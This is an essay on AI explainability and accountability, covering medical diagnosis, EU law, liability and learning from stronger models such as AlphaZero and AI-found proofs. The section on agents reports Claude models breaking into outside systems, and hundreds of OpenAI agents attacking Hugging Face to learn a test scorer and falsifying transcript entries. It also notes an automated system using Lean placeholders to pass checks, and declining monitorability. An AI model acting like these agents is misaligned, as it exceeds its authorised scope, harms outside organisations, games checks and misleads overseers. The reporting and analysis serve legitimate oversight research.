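In medicine, the gap between models and people on some tests is now far larger than in most of these experiments. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presented results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system built on language models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it simulates a panel of experts who decide what to ask the patient, order tests, revise their hypotheses and order more tests if needed. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult references.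 On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors. They were generalists, and iNews24's *의사보다 낫네* (2026), a South Korean news report, notes that hospitals would normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not show how patients would fare. A study with real patients has begun at a Boston hospital. Still, the gap is likely to grow. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese technology report, attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models, and says the best results came from GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI has since surpassed.

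A diagnosis has many possible answers, so the two-answer formula applies only to cases where either the doctor or the system is right, but not both. If their errors were independent, the doctor would be right in about 10% of those cases on the journal's test and 18% on the emergency test. On the journal's hard cases, a bad explanation would justify overriding the system only if explanations looked wrong to the doctor nearly nine times as often when the system was mistaken as when it was right. On the emergency cases, they would have to look wrong four and a half times as often.

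A doctor who always knew whether to believe their own judgement or the system's could still raise accuracy to about 89% on both tests. But none of the experiments above suggests that reading the system's explanation gives a doctor anything like that ability. Bansal and colleagues worry that explanations could instead reassure doctors into agreeing with the system where the law or medical ethics requires their independent judgement.

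### Reasons to explain anyway

An explanation can still be worth giving to the doctor along with the diagnosis, even if it never changes whether the doctor or the model is right.

Patients have to consent to treatment. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy wants to know what the doctors suspect, what else it could be and what the biopsy would settle. If the AI system gives only a diagnosis and a percentage, the doctor can't tell them. The explanation must also be faithful to how the system reached its recommendation, because a patient who agrees for a reason that played no part in it has not been properly informed.

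Explanations may also help the doctor learn. Colin and colleagues had people study a classifier that sorted leaves from two plant families, which non-experts find very hard. After five examples, people who had seen one of the better saliency maps predicted the classifier's answers about 83% of the time, against 70% for people without maps, although the gap narrowed with practice. These participants learned the classifier's rule, which is only as accurate as the classifier. Still, a doctor could pick up a diagnostic habit from explanations and use it when the system is down.

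The case for using explanations to check a model's accuracy is strongest when a patient is unusual or the model has a fact wrong or missing. Bansal and colleagues cite a model that had learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts became suspicious when they saw an explanation of the model as a whole. A doctor knows that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia, and might guess that the asthmatic patients in the records survived because they got more intensive care. The experts didn't need to predict deaths better than the model to notice the problem, because they knew something about hospitals that wasn't in the data.

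A doctor at the bedside often has knowledge of this kind. If the system's explanation says it ruled out a drug reaction because the patient takes no medication, and the patient has just mentioned taking some pills from a relative, the doctor has good reason to override it, however accurate the system is on average. The doctor is checking the facts that went into the diagnosis, which is much easier than judging the reasoning. The doctor could therefore be given a different job, such as collecting and verifying the facts while the system weighs them. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, compared both with people alone and with the better of the two, though this analysis was also exploratory.

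Overriding a model because its explanation seems unconvincing stops working when the model goes from about equal to people to clearly better. Selvaraju and colleagues expected transparency to establish appropriate trust when models are about equal to people. But in Bansal and colleagues' experiments at that level, explanations mostly increased agreement with the model, and plain confidence scores did as well or better. Once the model is far ahead, people's doubts about a single answer are usually mistaken, and more persuasive explanations won't help them tell which doubts to act on.

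A hospital could instead use its records to decide when doctors should override the system. If overrides had usually been right when the patient's history was incomplete and rarely right otherwise, the hospital could limit them to cases with incomplete histories. Nobody would have to judge whether an explanation was convincing, but the method works only for conditions where a biopsy, an operation or the later course of the illness shows who was right.

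## What can transparency do for accountability?

Suppose a hospital has worked out exactly when its doctors should override a diagnostic system, and the system still misses a tumour. The patient will want to know why it happened and who will answer for it, and accountability covers both.

Both demands remain when a model becomes more accurate. If a bank's model decides 100,000 loan applications and is right 95% of the time, 5,000 applicants get the wrong decision. At 99.5%, 500 do, and the bank still can't answer one of them by quoting its model's average accuracy. Reasons are also useful to an applicant whom the bank rightly refused, because she can find out what she would have to change, or discover that the bank relied on something it has no right to consider.

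Accuracy can also make a mistake harder to contest. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes a Tennessee woman whom police arrested in July 2025 on fraud and theft charges from North Dakota, after AI linked her to the crime. She stayed in jail until 24 December, when a judge dismissed the charges. With a more accurate system, police would arrest fewer innocent people, but they would also have better grounds for disbelieving the ones they did arrest.

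### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, unless a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still present their case, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 22 doesn't mention a right to an explanation, which comes from Article 15's requirement that people be given "meaningful information about the logic involved".

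In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice settled much of what explanation people are owed for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check went against her. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to follow them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

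A credit agency can easily carry out the Court's suggestion by raising the applicant's recorded income, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. The result is a true statement about how the model behaves, whatever goes on inside it. But many different changes might have reversed the decision, and the company chooses which to mention. If either a higher income or a different postcode would have got her the contract, a letter that mentions only income is true but leaves out what she might have complained about. Explaining the principles "actually applied" seems to require more than this, and current methods can't reliably do it for a large neural network. Attribution methods such as saliency maps are approximations, and a language model can fluently justify a refusal with reasons that played no part in the decision.

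The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret their output, and to supply instructions covering topics such as accuracy and known risks. Providers can meet most of these requirements through good testing and documentation, without examining the inside of the model.

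Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output when necessary. An override button is easy to provide, but knowing when to press it is much harder once the model is more accurate than the people overseeing it. Explanations did little to help with this in the experiments on reliance. As models improve, the oversight Article 14 requires may therefore become harder to achieve in practice, even if the paperwork looks the same.

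If an organisation bases a significant adverse decision about someone on a high-risk system's output, Article 86 gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. Ordinary records can establish the system's role by showing, for example, who saw a score and what they did with it. The main elements are harder to explain faithfully if the score determined the decision. Article 86 covers only certain listed uses. These don't include diagnostic software that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, so the patient with the missed tumour probably couldn't invoke the right.

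All three articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments known as the digital omnibus have postponed Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its date, but it depends on the postponed rules about which systems are high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can use it yet. For now, most people in Europe who want an explanation have to rely on the GDPR.

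In the United States, people may have to sue to learn anything. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a system that the insurer UnitedHealth used in deciding on nursing and rehabilitation care. A Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using the system. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it disclosed, but in March 2026 a federal court ordered it to produce policies, training materials, employee performance records and documents on how its AI review board worked. These documents are mostly about the people around the model, and for accountability they may be more useful than the model's weights. The performance records, for instance, could show whether managers penalised staff who departed from the model's predictions, which a saliency map could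 not show.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure can remedy this sort of company secrecy, but that opacity changes in kind as systems become more capable than the people overseeing them, and that disclosure can't remedy its strongest forms. A court can order a company to hand over a model's weights, but people may still be unable to understand them.

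### Rudin's case for simple models

In a 2019 article, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should make high-stakes decisions with models simple enough to need no separate explanation. Methods that explain a black box typically build a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, she reasoned, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong about one decision in ten, and the person affected can't tell whether their decision is among those.

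Rudin argued, against the usual objection, that simple models are often as accurate as complex ones for data in tables with meaningful columns. In her best-known example, a list of three rules predicts about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. Defendants can check whether the court has their age right, and can object to the use of sex as a factor. Rudin expected other such cases because, when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

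This argument is strong for credit scores and predictions of reoffending, and language models' progress in mathematics doesn't weaken it. It is weaker for images, although Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a label by showing similar parts of training pictures. It doesn't apply to open-ended work, because no short list of rules is enough to write software or answer a customer's letter. A bank that wants a model to read applicants' letters has to accept one that nobody fully understands or do without the service. It could still leave the lending decision to a simple scorecard, and Rudin's argument suggests that it should.

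### When the thing to explain is an agent

An agent is a model that carries out a task through a long series of actions, such as running programs and using websites, without a person directing each one. When an agent causes harm, there may be no single decision to explain. By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into companies' computers, and those companies were among the parties with a claim to an explanation.

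In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. In September, Anthropic published a fuller alignment assessment that added a fourth incident. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

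Blame depends largely on whether the model acted on an honest mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had regularly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September, the company had changed its mind and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

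Several kinds of evidence led to the revision. Anthropic's researchers reread the chain of thought and stopped the transcript at various points to ask the model what it was doing. They also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of these pieces to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly done so in its reasoning during the original run only about 1% of the time.

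Then they edited the evidence and ran the model again. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. With or without those stronger signs, it went on acting outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by that route.

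This is essentially the test the Court of Justice suggested for a phone contract, changing a fact to see whether the outcome changes. It is less conclusive for an agent because, while a credit model can be rerun on exactly the same form, Anthropic had to simulate the outside world's responses, and most of the new runs began partway through a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving.

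Anthropic also examined the model's internals. One tool turned activations into paragraphs of text, and another scored how closely an activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. The results only weakly suggested that what Mythos 5 wrote was sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated. Anthropic puts more trust in the model's written reasoning and answers to questions because researchers have more experience with them, although both depend on the model reporting its reasons faithfully. So even Anthropic, which has full access to the model, relied mainly on what the model wrote and on black-box experiments, and it found no single root cause in the training.

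### What outsiders could see at OpenAI

Investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had less information. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack during a cybersecurity test. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

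The investigators' main sources were about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Neither source contains activations. The investigators also couldn't question the prototype or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This made Anthropic's most informative experiments impossible for the model behind about 95% of the agents.

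The written record still showed that many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assignment. But METR estimates that agents had falsified entries in over 7% of the transcripts, although the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the three couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

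METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. METR could therefore say a lot about what the agents did and why, but could not say whether OpenAI had been careless, which is presumably what Hugging Face's lawyers would most want to know.

Investigators who depend on a company's permission also have a reason to be tactful. METR says it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic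 in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than a model's inputs and outputs, but in these cases even the outsiders' right to see and publish ordinary documents was in question.

Anthropic had already promised METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation of Anthropic's own four incidents. The agreement, which Anthropic announced in September, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets staff share confidential information.

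### Can someone answer for harm that nobody can explain?

Monitorability is the degree to which an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its actions, reasoning text and other evidence. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that models without monitorability undermine accountability, and that advances in capability must not reduce it. They start from the incidents of 2026 and call the Hugging Face attack a conspiracy. In law, a conspiracy is an agreement to do something unlawful, and METR could describe the agents' agreement only because they had written it down in words people could read. If their reasoning and messages had been unreadable, investigators would have had little evidence other than the damage.

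The same problem affects proposals for developers to design agents that obey the law, such as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025). Many laws distinguish between doing something knowingly and doing it by accident, and Anthropic needed two months and several methods to get even a partial answer about whether Mythos 5 had acted knowingly.

Monitorability may already be declining. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report how monitorable their models are. According to Constantin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has signatories file this information with the AI Office, which supervises such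 models in the EU. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. A filing can warn the regulator that a model has become harder to monitor, but it doesn't provide evidence to a company attacked by the model.

Hugging Face may not need that evidence. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Under a rule called strict liability, people who do either must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were. If the same rule applied to AI, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's agents had caused the damage, but not why. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says the two main weaknesses in current American law are the need to prove negligence and the tight limit on punitive damages, which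 courts add on top of compensation.

Some courts and legislators have already moved in this direction. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June ruling by a German court that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the defence that users could check them. If the summaries are Google's own statements, how the model produced a false one hardly matters. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and requires no proof of fault. A court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person can show that it is likely, so in such cases opacity counts against the manufacturer. But the directive compensates only individuals, so it would not help Hugging Face.

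The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, one of O'Keefe's co-authors, also defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most current AI products rest. Negligence applies only if the harm was foreseeable, so a developer might argue that the chain of events was too obscure for anyone to have predicted. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that excusing developers on this ground misplaces responsibility. The law is far from settled, and Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially where model developers are concerned.

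ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes two ways of relying less on lawsuits. One is no-fault schemes, which would compensate victims quickly without assigning blame. The other is to give companies immunity from liability in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. This second option looks worse as models become harder to understand, because the public would give up liability, which doesn't depend on explaining a model's behavior, for disclosures that become less informative.

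Weil's side has the stronger argument on broken computers and physical injuries. Payment for these harms can depend on the outcome, however capable the model is, provided somebody can trace the harm to its source. That isn't always possible. O'Keefe and Winter note that outside researchers only recently discovered an attack that OpenAI agents made in May on the software service RubyGems. For a refused loan, knowing the outcome and its source isn't enough. An applicant turned down because of her ethnicity and one turned down because of her debts receive the same letter, so we need to know the reasons to tell which of them the bank has wronged.

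Damages also come too late to prevent the harm they compensate. Delaney, Guest and Araujo point out in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that someone who reads a worrying intention in a model's reasoning can step in before it acts. A developer that has paid compensation also still has to work out what to fix. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead, while stronger hints that the network was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did. The two break-ins need different fixes, but strict liability would treat them alike.

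## Can people learn what a better-than-human model knows?

A doctor or a chess player may want a model's reasons in order to make better decisions without it, while an applicant whom a bank has refused wants them in order to contest the decision. The first purpose is knowledge extraction, which Selvaraju and colleagues expected to become the goal of transparency once AI was significantly stronger than people.

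Software had already taught people in a limited way. *Teaching categories to human learners with visual explanations* (2018) describes software that highlighted the parts of an image responsible for its label. On average, its learners did better on hard sorting tasks than people taught by existing methods. But the researchers knew what they wanted to teach. If a model knows more than anyone alive, nobody can specify in advance what people should learn from it.

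### Looking through the model

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger gave his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that people worried about AI had accepted too readily that somebody has to build agents, despite the dangers. Olah's alternative was "microscope AI", in which developers would train a model only to predict data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and then decide separately what to do with the findings.

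Olah used Google Translate as an example. Most people want its translations, and a linguist could learn something from those too. A microscope would give the linguist direct access to the knowledge of languages that the network uses to translate.

Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with agents, and he mostly counted on other benefits of interpretability, such as catching faults before release. For example, a shipping company's planners could spend a year studying a model that predicts demand very well, while a rival could have an agent book the ships today. Olah still had some hope that the field would turn away from agents. According to the post, a group of developers with a long lead might also be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time.

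### Finding an unknown idea in AlphaZero

Chess provides the clearest example of people learning from the inside of a stronger model. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath and colleagues still found many human concepts in its activations. Their main method looked for concepts that people had already defined, so it could not find new ones.

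In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for chess concepts that were new to people. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was rated 75 points higher, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the disagreements probably involved something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

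AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, which leaves a record of the line it preferred and of worse lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations along both kinds of line and looked for a direction that separated them. In symbols, they solved

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every move } t$$

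Here $z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations at one layer after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^{-}$ is the same for a worse line. The concept is $v$, a list of the same length. Multiplying $v$ by the activations, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives each position a score, which should be higher on the preferred line. The quantity $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the total size of the entries in $v$, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, so that the concept depends on few activations. (A list of nothing but zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so the preferred line has to win by some margin for the method to find anything.)

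Suppose a layer has only three activations. After a certain move they are 2, 5 and 1 on the preferred line and 2, 3 and 4 on the worse one. The list (0, 1, 0) gives the preferred line 5 points and the worse line 3, so it could represent the idea behind the choice. But so could (0, 0, −1), which gives them −1 and −4. More comparisons narrow down the candidates, so Schut and colleagues required the same list to give the preferred line the higher score move after move, and against several worse lines that branched off at different points. When a plan seemed to work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they required the preferred line to score lower instead.

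The researchers chose two late layers, each with 16,384 activations, where AlphaZero's games produced more independent patterns of activation than grandmasters' games did. In one of these layers, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and grandmasters' games produced 7,857.

This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless or already familiar. To find out which were teachable, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Control students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

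Next they tried to reconstruct each remaining concept from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. "Novel" therefore means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of human games, and some player may still have had the idea before.

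### Teaching it to grandmasters

Four of the world's best players, all winners of a world championship title, were the pupils. Each first attempted 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or explained anything in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

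| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, their scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which would all but rule out luck. But if we treat each concept as one observation, their counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the result is much less certain than the published standard error implies.

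The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. The players may have improved because they had warmed up on a few puzzles, or because AlphaZero's answers taught them to distrust the obvious move. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, though they think players this experienced are harder to influence that way. A comparison group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in random positions, as some of the student networks did, but world champions are scarce and each puzzle takes them a long time. The researchers call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

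In one of the puzzles, for example, the grandmaster made a natural move, putting a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first put the bishop on g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance justified this apparent waste of time because it weakened Black's king. A few moves later, White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterwards.

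In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may be unclear exactly what the two plans have in common, and that their descriptions may not capture the whole idea, so the grandmaster may have learned to use a concept that nobody could put into words.

### Words for ideas that people don't have

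*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for such concepts. When researchers label something in a network with an ordinary word, they tend to assume that it matches the human idea. For example, OpenAI found a single activation that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment. They expect such differences to grow as models surpass people. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that the deeper layers of a strong chess network matched human concepts less well than the early ones.

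Hewitt and colleagues argue that a long description in ordinary words does not fully replace a new word. They point out that people without the word "house" would have to describe one every time they mentioned it, and could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse". They accept that naming a concept is only a start, because people can refer to something without understanding it.

Their method uses the fact that a language model represents each word by a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers add a new word and train only its embedding, on examples of the kind of answer the word should produce. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple qualities, such as flattery and brevity, in a small Google model called Gemma. On average, a new word moved Gemma's answers 92% of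 the way from its normal behaviour to the training examples.

They then asked Gemma what the words meant, and tested each description by replacing the word with it in the prompt. The descriptions worked nearly as well, at 83%. But a description can work on a model without making sense to people. For the word that produced single-sentence answers, one of the synonyms Gemma gave was "lack", which no English speaker would guess means "brief". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request also shortened the replies of Google's larger Gemini model.

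People already understood all seven qualities, so the experiment tested whether new words can control a model. It is still unknown whether such words can teach people something new.

Another proposal is to have the model teach people itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a long conversation in which a model tracks what the user knows and finds confusing, and actively helps the user understand the model. One example is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. If a player understood sacrifices but struggled with slow manoeuvring, it might introduce an idea called "super_chess_37", set puzzles just beyond the player's ability and answer questions. The grandmasters in the chess study could look at AlphaZero's lines but could not ask it why their own move was worse.

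Such a tutor would be hard to evaluate, because each student would take the conversation in a different direction. It would also have to be honest. Kim and colleagues say that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model is uncooperative or successfully deceptive, and that methods that examine a model's internals may suit safety-critical work better. For future research, they suggest questioning a model while altering its activations, in the hope of catching contradictions.

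### Having, verifying and understanding a proof

A mathematician who proves a theorem by hand normally has the result, can verify it and understands why it is true. In 2026, AI made it possible to have some of these without the others.

The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is a good example. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on random inputs, which almost never contain a helpful pattern. They measured speed by how few times a computer has to read its input. If a quantum algorithm reads its input $T$ times, a polynomial of degree at most $2T$ gives the probability that it answers yes. The conjecture is that unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one bit of the input has a substantial influence on it. If so, an ordinary computer could read that bit, simplify the polynomial,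 and repeat with the next influential bit until the polynomial was nearly constant. For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, it would need at most polynomially more reads than the quantum computer.

The conjecture stayed open for more than fifteen years. On 6 November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence published *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), a proof its research system had found using a non-public Anthropic model. According to the Chinese news report *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (凤凰网, 2026), the system had a complete proof on the third day of its run. AI models wrote the mathematical statement, the first draft of the paper and a version in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. A person reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it.

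The company had a verified result, but understanding it took the work of four other researchers, who had earlier settled a special case. They worked through the proof and wrote an exposition for specialists. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), posted two days after the announcement, Aaronson said he believed the proof because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone over it and understood it, though he did not yet understand it himself.

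Aaronson also corrected a computer scientist who had told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out only a kind of speed-up that most specialists already doubted. It does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm, Shor's method for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern. Lean could not have prevented this mistake, because the proof was correct and the computer scientist had misunderstood what the theorem means.

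People were further from understanding other results. In October, OpenAI released 372 results, some with Lean certificates. The next day, Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years, but found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without AI help. When she asked OpenAI's Astra about one step, it answered by combining claims from all over the paper. This resembles the tutoring that Kim and colleagues have in mind, but here the Lean certificate supports the theorem even if Astra explains it wrongly.

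In these cases, researchers learned from what the models wrote, much as a linguist might learn from Google Translate's translations. This isn't microscope AI, because the researchers didn't need to look at the models' activations.

### Is a checked result enough?

Park's July essay, *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), argues that having a proof is not the same as understanding it: "A proof is a product. Understanding is a capacity." In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and put it into human mathematical language. Park says experts had to simplify and improve it before other mathematicians could build on it. Park fears that the United States is losing the people who can do this work. George Washington University admitted no new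 funded doctoral students in mathematics this year, and Harvard cut its doctoral intake by more than half.

Verification requires expertise too. Park describes a team that had an automated system translate the Erdős disproof into Lean. Lean's libraries lacked some of the necessary number theory, and the system filled the gap with placeholders that passed the computer's check but proved nothing. Another team finished a translation by assuming the two deepest results it needed. Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read a certificate to see what it proves and what it assumes.

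The reply to Park is that people can use a checked result without understanding it. Many papers in number theory prove something on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians can now drop that assumption without reading any of the proof, which runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the proof's ideas. He notes that as of 20 November, several AI results without a Lean certificate had been withdrawn, but none with one. Park accepts part of this reply, and wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that auditors can check without relying on the systems' own accounts.

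The reply is convincing for someone who only needs the theorem, but less so for someone who wants to adapt the proof to a related problem, which requires knowing why the proof works. They could ask the model to solve the related problem too, but then they would depend on the model more without learning any more from it.

Giving up on understanding mathematics would also make it harder to look inside models. Park recalls a small network that researchers had trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using a technique called the Fourier transform. The researchers could work this out only because they recognised Fourier's mathematics.

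### What chess and mathematics have that other fields lack

Extraction worked in these cases partly because the pupils could test what they had learned, by playing games or checking proofs in Lean. Doctors can run such tests only for some diseases, and may have to wait months for the results. Economic policy is even harder to test, because an outcome may take years to appear and may have many other causes.

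The people learning from the models were also exceptionally skilled. World champions still failed to match AlphaZero's move in about half of the final puzzles, and a casual player would probably have learned very little from its calculations. The researchers who explained the Aaronson-Ambainis proof had already solved part of the problem. Few fields have many people this close to the frontier, and even mathematics doesn't have enough of them to study hundreds of new proofs as fast as AI can produce them.

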